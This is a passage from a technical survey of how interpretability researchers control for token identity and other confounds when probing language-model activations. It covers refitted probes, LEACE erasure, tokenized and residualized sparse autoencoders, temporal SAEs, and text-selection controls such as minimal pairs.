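A probe that improves after a control is therefore a warning sign, though removing a confound can also uncover a real signal. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* reports slightly better predictions after removing sex, age and education, and attributes the improvement to leakage. The differences were small, and without a test on shuffled features, we can't rule out that the removal uncovered a real signal.

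Researchers can run that test on activations by shuffling them across tokens, subtracting the means as before and training the probe. A score above chance points to leakage. A score at chance doesn't exclude it, because shuffling also destroys any relation between the confound and the shape of the features' distribution. In one of Hamdan and colleagues' simulations, ordinary shuffling missed a leak that shuffling only within each confound group revealed.

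### Frozen and refitted probes

To check whether a removal worked, researchers often test the original probe on the altered activations. If it fails, this shows only that the alteration disturbed that probe. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which a binary property $y$ is stored twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads the first coordinate. Setting that coordinate to zero leaves $(0, y)$. The original probe fails, but a new one trained on the altered activations can recover $y$ exactly from the second coordinate.

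Jiang trained small sequence models on tasks such as tracking the depth of nested brackets, then deleted the direction a probe had found. In one transformer, probe accuracy was 1.000 before the deletion and 1.000 after refitting. In a Mamba model, it was 0.987 before and 0.988 after. The result was the same when Jiang deleted all the directions the probe used.

The mistake can affect conclusions about what a model uses. In a fine-tuned Pythia-160M, deleting the probe's direction at any one layer lowered accuracy by at most 3.6 percentage points on a task that requires tracking whether the number of ones is odd. Deleting 256 of the 768 dimensions by iterative nullspace projection removed 71% of the model's accuracy above chance, while random deletions of the same size removed 2.4%. A new probe could usually still recover the property from the pretrained models' activations, so the 71% probably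 understates the model's reliance on it.

LEACE handles Jiang's example in one step. It deletes the direction of the difference between the class means, here $(1,1)$, which leaves both classes at $(0,0)$. Iterative projection needs many steps because each step removes whichever direction the current classifier happens to use.

Larger models show the same contrast. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) used mathematics problems in eleven languages to estimate, for four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the ten directions that distinguish the languages' mean activations. They then deleted these directions from activations on a second set of problems. The accuracy of probes trained before the deletion fell to between 24.3% and 35.7% in three models but was still 94.6% in the fourth. Probes retrained after the deletion stayed above 99.7% in all four.

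Belrose and colleagues' theorem implies that removing ten dimensions should be enough to hide eleven languages from linear classifiers. But the theorem guarantees this only for the data used to estimate the means, and here the directions came from different problems. The languages' means probably differed slightly between the two sets, and a linear classifier can detect even a small remaining difference if the activations vary little in that direction. After any subtraction or erasure, researchers should therefore refit the probe for the confound on the altered activations and test it on documents not used to estimate the means.

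### Removing input similarity from similarity matrices

Some analyses compare two networks without any labels. They compute the similarity between every pair of activations in each network, then measure how well the two matrices of similarities agree. Inputs that resemble each other tend to have similar activations in any network, so the matrices can agree even when neither network has learned anything. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, remove this effect with a regression on the matrix $K^0$ of similarities between the inputs themselves:

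$$dK = K - \hat\alpha K^0, \qquad \hat\alpha = \frac{\sum_{ij} K^0_{ij}K_{ij}}{\sum_{ij} (K^0_{ij})^2}.$$

The researchers tested the correction on image networks. In the first layer, two networks with randomised weights had a similarity of 0.99 on a scale up to 1, higher than the 0.95 between a trained network and a fine-tuned copy of it. The correction lowered these scores to 0.43 and 0.72. It helped mainly in early layers. In the fourth of eight blocks, the corrected measure distinguished all 50 pairs of related networks from random ones, while the original distinguished none or 28%, depending on how the researchers had made the random networks. From the fifth block on, both measures missed almost all the related pairs.

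For language models, $K^0$ could hold the similarities between token embeddings, or 1 for each pair of identical tokens and 0 for all other pairs. The second choice lowers the similarity of all identical pairs by the same amount, although the activations of some words vary more with context than others. Leaving identical pairs out of the comparison avoids assuming that token identity affects them all equally.

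### Choosing between the methods

| Situation | Method | Check |
|---|---|---|
| No labels, as when clustering activations | Subtract token and position means estimated on separate text | Refit a probe for the token on the residuals |
| Linear regression with labels | Subtract means from activations and labels, with any penalty only on the probe | Compare with a joint regression that leaves the input statistics unpenalised |
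| Logistic or nonlinear probe | Condition on a lookup table or on embeddings | Tune the probe with the activation and the probe without it equally |
| SAE latents or other features with many exact zeros | Condition on the token | If subtracting anyway, repeat the analysis on shuffled features |
| Confound with few classes, such as language or part of speech, in a running model | Erase with LEACE, layer by layer | Refit the probe on new text and compare with random deletions |
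| Token identity, at any layer | Subtract each type's own mean, since a complete projection would delete everything | Train a nonlinear probe for the token as well |
| Confound strongly associated with the label | Condition, or erase within each label | Test for the confound separately in each class |
| Comparison of two networks by similarity | Regress out input similarity, or drop pairs of identical tokens | Run the same comparison on randomised networks |

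## Training sparse autoencoders with the token part separated

The methods so far change activations after the model has computed them, or change a probe's input. Subtraction works poorly on SAE latents because it can reveal the token wherever a latent is zero. Researchers can instead account for the token while training the SAE, so that fewer latents represent it.

### Why so many latents describe common tokens

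SAE training minimises the average squared error over all tokens, so a latent lowers the error by roughly the squared length it accounts for, multiplied by the share of tokens on which it does so. If the part of the activation specific to "the" has a squared length of 1, and "the" makes up 1 in 50 tokens, a latent for it lowers the average error by 0.02. A latent for a kind of legal argument might account for a squared length of 4, but if it fires on 1 token in 10,000, it lowers the error by only 0.0004. Token latents also use little of the sparsity budget, since one active latent can reconstruct most of the part of the activation specific to a token.

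*Tokenized SAEs*, by Thomas Dooms and Daniel Wilhelm, also argues that some activations recur far more often than others in SAE training. An activation depends only on the tokens up to its position, so the activation for "the" directly after the beginning-of-sequence marker is the same vector in every text that starts with "the". If a researcher cuts 300 million tokens into texts of 256 tokens and 5% of them start with "the", the SAE receives that vector about 59,000 times. Most sequences of ten tokens occur only once. In OpenWebText, Dooms and Wilhelm counted about 2,000 n-grams that could reach the SAE over a million times as often as an arbitrary n-gram.

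Activations rarely repeat exactly later in a text, so the argument also depends on short contexts approximating long ones. In GPT-2 small, the last three tokens usually give an activation close to that of the full context, though the part that all activations share inflates the cosine similarity. Ranking the candidates by similarity avoids most of that problem. Dooms and Wilhelm took the last activation of about 38,000 prompts and looked for the most similar unigram activation in the whole vocabulary. In every layer and model they tested, the best match was the prompt's own last token, or a variant differing only in spaces or capitals, more than 20% of the time. Random guessing would succeed about once in 50,000 attempts. They claim only that short contexts approximate the activation, not that they preserve the model's predictions.

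### Counting token latents in GPT-2 small

Dooms and Wilhelm got the idea while browsing Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE latents, where the great majority of latents seemed to respond to tokens rather than context. Using RES-JB, a public set of SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 small, they estimated that 35–45% of latents reconstruct common unigrams and almost 70% reconstruct common bigrams. The groups overlap, since a latent for "of" also helps reconstruct "of the". The estimates are rough because the paper gives no threshold for what counts as reconstruction.

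A more direct test is to pass each token type through the model alone, after the beginning-of-sequence marker, and record which latents fire. At layer 8, 76% of the latents fired on at least one token. Dooms and Wilhelm then checked whether these responses predicted where a latent fires in longer texts. For 39% of the latents that fired, the token that activated the latent most strongly was a match, and for 66%, at least one activating token was a match. These are about 30% and 50% of all latents, below and above the estimate of 35–45%.

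Dooms and Wilhelm also examined the first 21 latents of a layer 8 SAE by hand. Thirteen responded to a single token, such as "Pier" or "told", or to a small set of tokens, such as "solved", "addressed" and "resolved". Some latents that fired on no single token responded to longer phrases, but a minority of the dictionary didn't fire on any of the 212,000 most common n-grams of up to six tokens. They found the behaviour of these latents more interesting.

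The test can be wrong in both directions. A latent for plant biology might fire on "photosynthesis" alone and so not count as contextual, although it also fires on passages without that word. A latent that detects "Angeles" only after "Los" would count as contextual, although two adjacent tokens explain it completely.

A larger dictionary doesn't remove token latents. When Dooms and Wilhelm repeated the test on GPT-2 SAEs of increasing size, the smallest had no room for individual tokens, medium ones had latents that covered several tokens, and the largest had latents for specific tokens. Top-ranked reasoning latents in newer models show a similar pattern. Ma and colleagues scored how concentrated each of these latents' activation was on a small set of tokens, and 30–78% scored above 0.5, depending on the model, layer and dataset. Averages ranged from 0.402 for Gemma 3 4B to 0.714 for Gemma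 3 12B.

An SAE has to reconstruct the whole activation, including the part that encodes the token, so token latents aren't necessarily mistakes. But SAEs trained on random transformers also contain token latents, so finding them is weak evidence that the model learned any particular feature in training. Token latents also take up dictionary entries that could describe context.

### A lookup table in the decoder

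A tokenized SAE gives the token part its own place in the reconstruction. The encoder stays the same, and the decoder adds one more vector, which depends only on the current token:

$$\hat{x}_t = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x_t)\,d_i + \ell(w_t).$$

As before, $f_i(x_t)$ is the strength of latent $i$, $d_i$ is its direction and $b_d$ is a fixed offset. The new term $\ell(w_t)$ is the row for token $w_t$ in a lookup table with one learned vector per token type. If the table supplies the average activation for "the", a latent that fires on every "the" and adds the same vector no longer lowers the error. A latent that fires on "the" in mathematical prose still lowers it, because the table gives every "the" the same vector.

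With the latents held fixed, the best row for a token type $v$ is the average of what the rest of the decoder leaves unexplained:

$$\ell(v) = \mu_v - b_d - \frac{1}{n_v}\sum_{t:\,w_t=v}\;\sum_i f_i(x_t)\,d_i.$$

Each row of the table therefore learns the mean activation for its token type, minus the latents' average contribution for that type. Like any type mean, it can include effects of the token's typical context. In practice, the rows stay close to the unigram activations used to initialise them (median cosine similarity 0.91).

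The encoder of an SAE is often initialized as the transpose of the decoder, so that the SAE roughly copies its input. The unigram activations also approximate the input, so adding both at full strength would produce a vector that is too long. Dooms and Wilhelm therefore multiply the unigram activations by $\alpha$ and the encoder weights by $1-\alpha$. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 worked well throughout. During training, the effective weight of the table settled near 0.6 in GPT-2's middle layers and 0.5 in its later ones, and at 0.45 and 0.4 in the corresponding layers of Pythia-1.4B. Runs from different starting values ended at different weights and losses, so training doesn't reliably find the best balance.

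The token table works better with a higher learning rate than the rest of the SAE, because each row changes only when its token occurs. In a GPT-2 SAE with 12,288 latents, 30 of them active per token, the average latent is active on 10 of the 4,096 tokens in a batch. The average row is used 0.08 times, about 120 times less often. Dooms and Wilhelm suggested on theoretical grounds multiplying the table's learning rate by the number of active latents, but higher rates worked better, and they settled on 0.01 for the table and 0.0001 for the rest.

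The table is needed only for reconstruction, so a researcher can run the encoder alone to see which latents fire, as with any other SAE.

### Results on GPT-2 small and Pythia-1.4B

At layer 8 of GPT-2 small, tokenized SAEs matched the reconstruction of ordinary SAEs with about 25% fewer active latents. This count leaves out the table's vector, but that adds only one vector per token, or about 3% at 30 active latents, which is too little to explain the reduction. Across the layers of GPT-2 small, tokenized SAEs reached the final error of ordinary SAEs 6–10 times faster.

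For Pythia-1.4B, Dooms and Wilhelm trained TopK SAEs with 50 active latents at three layers. They replaced the model's activations with the reconstructions and measured the relative increase in its prediction loss:

| | Layer 12 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK SAE | 7.6% | 8.1% | 15.5% |
| Tokenized TopK SAE | 4.5% | 5.5% | 12.1% |
| Reduction of the increase | 41% | 32% | 22% |

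The table helped at every layer, but its relative benefit fell by almost half between layers 12 and 20. This is consistent with the idea that the token matters less as context accumulates, which Dooms and Wilhelm discuss as a possible weakness. All six SAEs were undertrained, at 70 million tokens each, so the trend could change with more training.

Separating out the token part removed most of the token latents. When Dooms and Wilhelm ran each token through the model alone, fewer than 5% of the latents in each tokenized SAE fired strongly on any single token. They also took the text on which each latent fires most strongly and, starting from the last token, added earlier ones until the latent reached 90% of its maximum. More latents in the tokenized SAE than in the standard one needed at least three tokens.

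They also rated 20 latents from each of five layer 8 SAEs for complexity and consistency, without knowing which SAE each latent came from. The complexity scale runs from 1 (a single token) to 5 (deep meaning), and the consistency scale runs from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (no exceptions).

| SAE | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| RES-JB | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Standard | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| Standard, tokenized | 3.4 | 2.9 |
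| TopK | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| TopK, tokenized | 4.2 | 3.0 |

If ratings within an SAE have a standard deviation of 1, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.3. The gains in complexity, 1.8 and 1.3 points, are well above that, but the 0.2 drop in the standard SAE's consistency is smaller than the standard error. The comparison with RES-JB is weaker evidence because RES-JB's complexity is only half a point lower than the tokenized TopK SAE's. Dooms and Wilhelm call the ratings preliminary.

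### Limits and the 50,000 extra vectors

Tokenized SAEs have more dead latents, which never fire or fire only very weakly. In layers 5 to 10 of GPT-2 small, 10–50% of latents were dead, up to twice the share in ordinary TopK SAEs. The table also triples the memory needed for a 12,288-latent SAE on GPT-2 small, adding 38.6 million numbers to the SAE's 18.9 million weights. Training takes only 3–5% longer. Dooms and Wilhelm had no answer to the concern that the method may not work on the outputs of attention and MLP layers, where the token may be less prominent than in the residual stream.

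They also considered the objection that wide SAEs may have enough room for token latents anyway, and replied that researchers were mostly using dictionaries of about 25,000 entries. That reply is weaker now that Heap and colleagues have trained dictionaries of 262,144 entries. The test on SAEs of increasing size is a better reply because it showed that wider dictionaries have more specific token latents.

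A reader of Dooms and Wilhelm's online post raised a more serious objection. The table adds about 50,000 vectors to a dictionary of about 12,000, so a fair comparison would give the ordinary SAE the same number. They replied that a tokenized SAE with 8 latents per dimension had a lower error than an ordinary one with 64, both with 30 active latents. The tokenized SAE has 6,144 latents and 50,257 table rows, which is slightly more vectors than the ordinary SAE's 49,152 latents. But the rows have no encoder weights, so the tokenized SAE has about 48 million parameters, compared with 75 million for the ordinary one. This suggests that the gain doesn't come from size alone.

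The comparison doesn't settle the objection, because the ordinary SAE was trained on only 130 million tokens and was improving slightly faster at the end. The reader proposed a stricter test, with 300 million tokens, equal numbers of vectors, and one latent fewer for the tokenized SAE to make up for its table. Dooms and Wilhelm agreed that this was fair. The reader added that even this test would be imperfect, because a table row is either present or absent, while a latent's strength varies. About 25% of the latents in the large ordinary SAE were similar to rows of the table, so it had learned part of the table by itself.

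Another reader suggested subtracting the token's row before the encoder as well. This would be closer to residualizing, because the encoder of a tokenized SAE still receives the whole activation and can recognise the token from it. The table removes the incentive to learn pure token detectors, but the encoder can still use the token in combination with its context, so a low error doesn't show that the remaining latents ignore the token. Dooms and Wilhelm had tried removing the unigram directions from the encoder and found that latents for multi-word names became harder to interpret (covered in a later section).

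### ReSAE: subtracting what an earlier layer predicts

A different way to narrow an SAE's target is to subtract the part of an activation that an earlier layer already predicts. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, were concerned with duplication between layers. The residual stream carries most information forward, so separate SAEs at different layers learn many of the same directions. Their method works on a chosen list of layers, which is 0, 6, 12 and 18 for Pythia-1.4B:

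1. For each pair of neighbouring layers in the list, fit a ridge regression that predicts the later activation from the earlier one, $x^{(12)} \approx A\,x^{(6)} + c$, on 500,000 tokens.
2. Subtract the prediction from the later activation.
3. Train an SAE on the remainder, after scaling it to a standard size.
4. To reconstruct the full activation, start from the first layer's reconstruction and work up the list, applying each regression and adding the next SAE's output.

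In symbols, the last step is

$$\hat{x}^{(12)} = A\,\hat{x}^{(6)} + c + \hat{r}^{(12)},$$

where $\hat{r}^{(12)}$ is the layer 12 SAE's reconstruction of the remainder, back in its original scale.

Whether this removes token identity depends on what "layer 0" means, which the paper defines only as the hidden state at a selected layer. If it is the token embedding, the regression for layer 6 is the same as the embedding regression in an earlier section, and the SAE is trained on the layer 6 activation minus the part that is linearly predictable from the token. If it is the output of the first transformer layer, the regression also subtracts contextual information added by that layer's attention. On Gemma-2-9B, the selected layers start at layer 2, so the starting activation already contains context.

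The first SAE in both models is trained without removing the token part, because Poduval and colleagues only subtract the mean activation there. At layers 12 and 18, the regression removes learned context along with the token. Suppose the model computes a feature for legal text at layer 4 and carries it forward unchanged. The feature can appear in the SAE for layer 6 but is largely missing from the remainder at layer 12, although a probe on the layer 12 activation would find it. ReSAE can therefore support a claim that a layer adds something, but it would be a poor way to list everything a layer represents.

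Poduval and colleagues compared ReSAEs with ordinary SAEs after 500 million tokens of training. Both had 65,536 latents per layer. In the table, $k$ is the average number of active latents per layer.

| Measure | Model | Ordinary | ReSAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, $k$ from 40 to 320 | Pythia-1.4B | 0.823–0.902 | 0.780–0.864 |
| Redundancy of decoder directions, $k = 80$ | Pythia-1.4B | 0.222 | 0.189 |
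| Probe accuracy from five latents, $k = 40$ | Pythia-1.4B | 0.849 | 0.879 |
| Probe accuracy from one latent, $k = 160$ | Gemma-2-9B | 0.786 | 0.840 |
| Increase in loss with all chosen layers replaced in turn, $k = 160$ | Gemma-2-9B | 1.591–2.371 | 0.743–1.093 |
| Removal of a spurious attribute, $k = 160$ per layer | Pythia-1.4B | −0.013 | −0.124 |

Redundancy is the cosine similarity between each direction and its nearest neighbour, averaged over the dictionary, so lower is better. ReSAEs reconstruct less of the variance but preserve more of the model's predictions. When each SAE on Pythia received the model's original activations, ReSAEs gave a lower loss at every $k$. At $k = 320$ their loss was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the unmodified model. Poduval and colleagues conclude that residualizing directs the dictionary towards the parts of the activation that later layers use.

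The improvement in loss could also come partly from the ReSAE using more latents. By the reconstruction formula, its output at layer 18 sums about $4k$ latents from all four SAEs, while an ordinary SAE uses $k$. Replacing the activation at layer 18 overwrites the whole residual stream, so later layers receive only that reconstruction. A fairer test would compare a ReSAE at $k = 80$ with an ordinary SAE at $k = 320$. However, the ReSAE doesn't explain more variance than an ordinary SAE at equal $k$, so the extra latents may not account for the whole improvement in loss.

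When each layer's reconstruction was fed into the next on Pythia, ordinary SAEs gave a lower loss than ReSAEs at the smallest values of $k$, the number of latents that can be active, but ReSAEs gave a lower loss at 160 and 320. Anything an early SAE fails to encode is missing from every later reconstruction.

The last row of the table matters most for controlling confounds. For this test, researchers delete the latents associated with a spurious attribute and check whether a classifier then relies on the intended property instead. ReSAEs mostly scored lower on Pythia, possibly because deleting their latents in several layers at once also removes useful information. Poduval and colleagues note that an affine map does not remove nonlinear predictable structure, while a more powerful predictor might subtract features worth interpreting.

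### Separating what the context predicts

Temporal Feature Analysis divides activations in the opposite way to tokenized SAEs. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Priors in Time* because an ordinary SAE treats each token as independent of the ones before it, although neighbouring activations have much in common. In the models they studied, the activations of the 500 preceding tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance of the current one. Some of that would be expected by chance, since 500 random vectors in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions would account for about 22% of the variance of random noise.

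Their method writes each activation as $x_t = D z_{p,t} + D z_{n,t}$, using the same dictionary $D$ for both parts. An attention layer computes the predictable code $z_{p,t}$ as a weighted combination of codes for earlier tokens. A standard SAE step then computes the sparse novel code $z_{n,t}$ from what remains. The predictable part still depends on the current token, because the current activation is the query that determines how much weight each earlier token gets.

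Reconstruction on Gemma-2-2B was as good as with ordinary SAEs, and explained variance on web text was 0.79 for both. The predictable part supplied about 80% of the reconstruction's length but explained only 17% of the variance by itself, while the novel part explained 66%. The component that all activations share probably contributes to this difference, since it adds length but no variance.

The novel code is unsuitable for a researcher who wants to remove token identity. Lubana and colleagues found that, like ordinary SAEs, it mainly follows the fast-changing part of the activation, with a similarity of 0.75 to that part and 0.19 to the slow-changing one. When they clustered tokens from a story, ordinary SAE codes grouped them by word, while the predictable codes grouped them by event. But the predictable code isn't sparse, so it lacks the short list of active latents that makes an SAE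 easy to read.

Training can also fail. In Llama, the novel code often took over the reconstruction, leaving the predictable code unused, until the researchers changed the rule that selects active latents. At layer 26 of Llama, about 81% of the way through the model, the predictable part did not come to dominate. Lubana and colleagues suggest that ordinary SAEs may suit deep layers better.

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling et al., 2025) keeps all the latents sparse but divides them into two groups. The first 20% must be able to reconstruct the activation alone, and the other 80% reconstruct what is left. An additional loss trains the first group to take similar values on adjacent tokens and different values on tokens from other texts. On Gemma-2-2B, probes on these SAEs identified the subject of exam questions better than probes on ordinary SAEs, and were little or no worse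 at identifying parts of speech. The SAEs explained 0.75 of the variance, compared with 0.75 and 0.76 for two ordinary kinds of SAE.

The loss discourages latents that fire on single tokens, but a latent that tracks position could satisfy it as well as one that tracks the topic, because adjacent tokens have almost the same position and tokens from other texts usually have different ones. The choice of tokens to compare also matters. When Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with a random one from the preceding 25 or so in Pythia-160M, probes became better at identifying which question a token came from (by 0.11) and worse at identifying its part of speech (by 0.10).

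Both methods fix in advance which part of the code should carry context. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, let training decide how long each latent lasts. Latent $j$ has a state that combines its previous state with its new activation $a_j$:

$$h_j^{(t)} = \lambda_j\,h_j^{(t-1)} + (1-\lambda_j)\,a_j^{(t)}.$$

The decoder rebuilds the activation from these states. A state decays by half after about 7 tokens when $\lambda_j = 0.9$, and after about 69 when $\lambda_j = 0.99$. In Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, most latents learned short timescales and a few learned long ones. A probe on the slowest latents predicted the subject of a text nearly as well as a probe on latents chosen using subject labels. Researchers can therefore use the timescale to set aside likely token latents without labels, although a slow latent could still track position.

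The method adds one parameter per latent, about 16,000 in total. With the same dictionary size, the attention layer of Temporal Feature Analysis adds about a billion. Luo and colleagues report better reconstruction than Temporal Feature Analysis at an equal budget.

The most drastic change is to stop reconstructing the activations of single tokens. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) averages activations from layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and trains SAEs on the averages. One version reconstructs the chunk's own average, and another predicts the average of the neighbouring chunk. The model processes the two chunks separately so that no information passes between them.

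The researchers sampled 1,000 latents from each dictionary and counted those whose most strongly activating passages shared a concept that no fixed phrase or punctuation pattern could explain. These made up 34.8% of the sample for the SAE that reconstructs its own chunk and 17.2% for an ordinary token-level SAE. After they removed cue words such as "wait" from reasoning texts, the chunk SAE still detected 66% of backtracking cases, while both token-level SAEs detected fewer than 5%.

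Averaging still keeps information about the words, however, because a chunk's average embedding reflects how often each token appears in it, as with the layer-zero probe on a span. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that pooling keeps surface details. Predicting the neighbouring chunk discards wording specific to one chunk, but two passages about volcanoes will usually share words such as "lava". A chunk latent also doesn't show which token triggered it, so researchers can't check what it responds to by passing each token through the model alone.

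## Controlling through the choice of texts

Tokenized SAEs and similar methods change what the dictionary learns. Researchers can also leave the activations as they are and choose texts in which the token no longer predicts the label. This avoids the error that comes from estimating the token's contribution to the activations, but the texts become scarcer or less natural as the control gets stricter.

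### The same token in different contexts

The simplest control of this kind compares occurrences of one token type, as Jeong and colleagues did with "the" and "so" in different reasoning steps. Every occurrence has the same embedding, and the layers add the same context-independent information to it, so neither can explain a difference in activations between labels. Neighbouring words, topic and position can still differ between labels.

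Comparing activations within a single token type controls for token identity more fully than subtracting token means. Subtracting means still lets a nonlinear probe identify many types by the spread of their residuals, whereas token identity doesn't vary within a single type. A researcher can pool many types and keep this advantage by sampling each type equally often under each label.

The texts stay natural, but only common tokens supply enough examples. In the million-token corpus from the section on token means, about 1,750 of the 50,000 types occur at least 50 times, and these make up 71% of the tokens. If the label applies to one occurrence in ten, a type needs 500 occurrences to supply 50 positive examples, and only about 175 types have that many.

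Punctuation avoids the shortage, because almost every sentence ends with a full stop or a question mark. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* reads the activation at that final mark in 25 models, so the current token hardly varies between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The paper also subtracts each token's mean activation.

### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two texts that differ in one small respect and have different labels, such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump". The two texts match in topic, length and every word but one. A probe can still use the word that differs if "likes" occurs only in the ungrammatical sentences. Adding the pair "This dog likes to jump" and "This dog like to jump" fixes this, because every word then occurs equally often under both labels and a word-counting classifier performs at chance.

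Adjacent words still reveal whether a sentence is grammatical, since "dogs likes" and "dog like" occur only in the ungrammatical sentences. Sentences such as "The key to the cabinets are on the table" remove that cue too, because "cabinets are" is ordinary English.

A pair can also be used to check the probe. Neither sentence has an error before the changed word, so a probe there should fail. In the study of 25 models, probes at that position scored between 2.6 percentage points below and 1.7 points above probes with shuffled labels. The researchers therefore counted a probe as successful only if it beat shuffled labels by at least 5 points.

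Grammatical sentences are usually more probable than ungrammatical ones, and minimal pairs don't remove this difference. To separate the two properties, researchers in one study trained probes on grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth and ungrammatical sentences from the most probable fifth. Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model.

A score can do well on minimal pairs but poorly at classifying single sentences. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe with the model's mean per-token log-probability. On Dutch minimal pairs, Gemma-2-9B's log-probability was higher for the grammatical sentence in 86% of pairs, but its AUROC over all the sentences was only 0.63. The probe was correct on 84% of pairs and had an AUROC of 0.73. Differences in topic and length cancel within a pair, but they make the ranking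 of unrelated sentences less accurate.

Good pairs take effort to write, so benchmarks often generate them from templates, which makes the sentences resemble one another. Wang, Qiu and colleagues instead took 50,000 sentences from news and books and corrupted them by inserting or deleting one to five tokens or by shuffling five neighbouring ones. Shuffling keeps exactly the same words and length, while insertion and deletion change both.

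They then tested the probe on linguists' benchmarks, where the errors look quite different, so cues specific to random damage would help little. The probe did better than log-probability on the grammaticality benchmarks but worse on pairs where both sentences are grammatical and only one is plausible, as one would expect if it tracks grammar more than plausibility.

### Word types held out of probe training

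Researchers can divide the vocabulary so that the test words never appear as probed tokens in training. Memorising individual words then doesn't help a probe on the test, whereas a control task measures how much the probe memorises. Test words can still resemble training words, however. A probe that has learned "Boston" and "Chicago" can classify "Tulsa" from its embedding, so researchers also need to train and test the layer-zero probe on the same split.

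The split also doesn't control which words appear in the context. If "Boston" is a training word and "Tulsa" a test word, the activation at "Tulsa" may still contain information about a nearby "Boston". Preventing this requires test texts made only of held-out words, which hardly exist. If a fifth of content words are held out at random, about one in ten million sentences with ten content words would have all ten held out. Only 11% would have none held out and be suitable for training.

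The split causes few problems for single tokens, except in small categories. English has few determiners, so holding out a fifth of them leaves only a handful of words to test on.

Changing the language replaces nearly all the words. When Wang and colleagues applied their English probes to six other languages, the AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.83 and usually matched or exceeded that of log-probability. The lower values are close to chance, so the results are evidence of some signal shared across languages, though a modest one in the smaller models.

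### Nonsense words in intact syntax

Researchers who study syntax can replace the words in a text with invented ones. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested probes that predict how many steps apart two words are in a sentence's parse tree. They trained the probes on normal English, using BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. They then tested them on sentences in which pseudowords replaced words of the same part of speech and inflection, so that a plural noun, for example, replaced a plural noun. They called these Jabberwocky sentences, after Lewis Carroll's poem.

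The replacement removes word meanings and co-occurrence patterns. It keeps sentence length, the parse tree, function words and word endings, and the endings still carry much information about parts of speech.

One kind of probe, scored by the percentage of correct links in the tree, lost an average of 15.4 points across the three models. On BERT it still led the best baseline by 20.4 points. The other kind, scored by the rank correlation between predicted and true distances, was compared with a baseline that ignores the words and returns the most common tree for each sentence length. BERT's lead over this baseline fell from 0.078 to 0.037 and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, below the 0.584 from linking each word to the next.

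The drop shows that the probes had relied partly on word meanings, but it doesn't show how much syntax the models represent. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell point out that the problem may be in the probes, which weren't trained on such text. The models weren't trained on it either, so it could have degraded their activations. Training the probes on nonsense sentences would address the first problem, but 1,361 pseudowords were too few. The study remains useful mainly for its word-blind baselines, which score the same on both kinds of text and so show how well a probe can do using sentence length alone.

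### Texts matched on length and vocabulary

When the label applies to whole passages, researchers can match the passages under each label on length and vocabulary, as Jeong and colleagues did for spans with similar words. Matching equalises only the measured properties, so the groups can still differ in word order or in a few words that reveal the label. It also discards texts that have no match. If correct answers average 300 tokens and incorrect ones 400, with a standard deviation of 100, researchers can pair only about 62% of each group by length. The remaining answers average 350 tokens, so the correct ones are unusually long and the incorrect ones unusually short.

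Retrieval tests can do the reverse by limiting the wording shared between texts that belong together. Wang and colleagues searched for a passage's neighbour among 749 candidates of equal length. The passage and its neighbour shared at most 10% of their words. Their chunk-level SAE that predicts neighbouring chunks ranked the right candidate in its top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the best token-level SAE and 0.7% for guessing. Related words such as "eruption" and "lava" can still connect two passages, so an average of token embeddings would have been a useful extra baseline.

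Similarity between training and test texts matters even when both come from well-designed benchmarks. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* measures transfer across all pairs of 40 datasets, each made up of minimal pairs for one kind of grammatical error. Similar sentence lengths and shared words were associated with better transfer, both at the word where the error appears and at the end of the sentence. Neither was associated with transfer at the position before the error, where there is nothing to detect.

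Probes were also more accurate when the training and test datasets covered the same type of error, by 14.0 points on average at the error and 6.6 at the end of the sentence. Some of the accuracy that seems to reflect knowledge of a particular rule may therefore come from similarity between sentences. Accuracy persisted after a regression on similarity, but a regression removes only the linear effect of the properties the researchers measured.

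Testing probes on text from a different source than their training data gives stronger evidence. Probes trained on examples from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook were also tested on all 67 datasets of the benchmark. The share of datasets on which they succeeded ranged from 13% for the smallest Pythia model to 94% for Qwen3-14B.

### Injecting cue words into text without reasoning

Ma and colleagues started with the usual contrast between reasoning texts and other texts, then added the missing kind of text by inserting words typical of reasoning into texts that contain no reasoning.

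They took 1,000 samples from a reasoning corpus and 1,000 from the Pile, a collection of general text, and cut each to 64 tokens. One reasoning corpus consisted of hard mathematics problems with worked solutions, and the other of general questions with written-out reasoning. For each latent, they recorded its highest activation in each sample and computed Cohen's $d$,

$$d = \frac{\text{mean on reasoning text} - \text{mean on other text}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}.$$

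The 100 latents with the largest $d$ became the candidates. In the Gemma 3 models, the two reasoning corpora shared only 11 to 32 of these 100 at a given layer, which is a reason to doubt that the candidates track reasoning in general.

For each candidate, Ma and colleagues ranked tokens by the latent's average activation on them in the reasoning corpus. They then altered the ordinary text in eight ways. Some inserted three of the latent's top ten tokens, by putting them in front, scattering them, listing them with commas or replacing existing words. Others inserted two word pairs, one three-word sequence, or tokens together with their usual context. They compared 500 altered samples with 500 unaltered ones and kept the largest effect for each latent:

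- "token-driven" for $d \geq 0.8$ with $p < 0.01$;
- "partially token-driven" for $d$ from 0.5 to 0.8 with $p < 0.01$;
- "weakly token-driven" for $d$ from 0.2 to 0.5 with $p < 0.05$;
- "context-dependent" for anything less.

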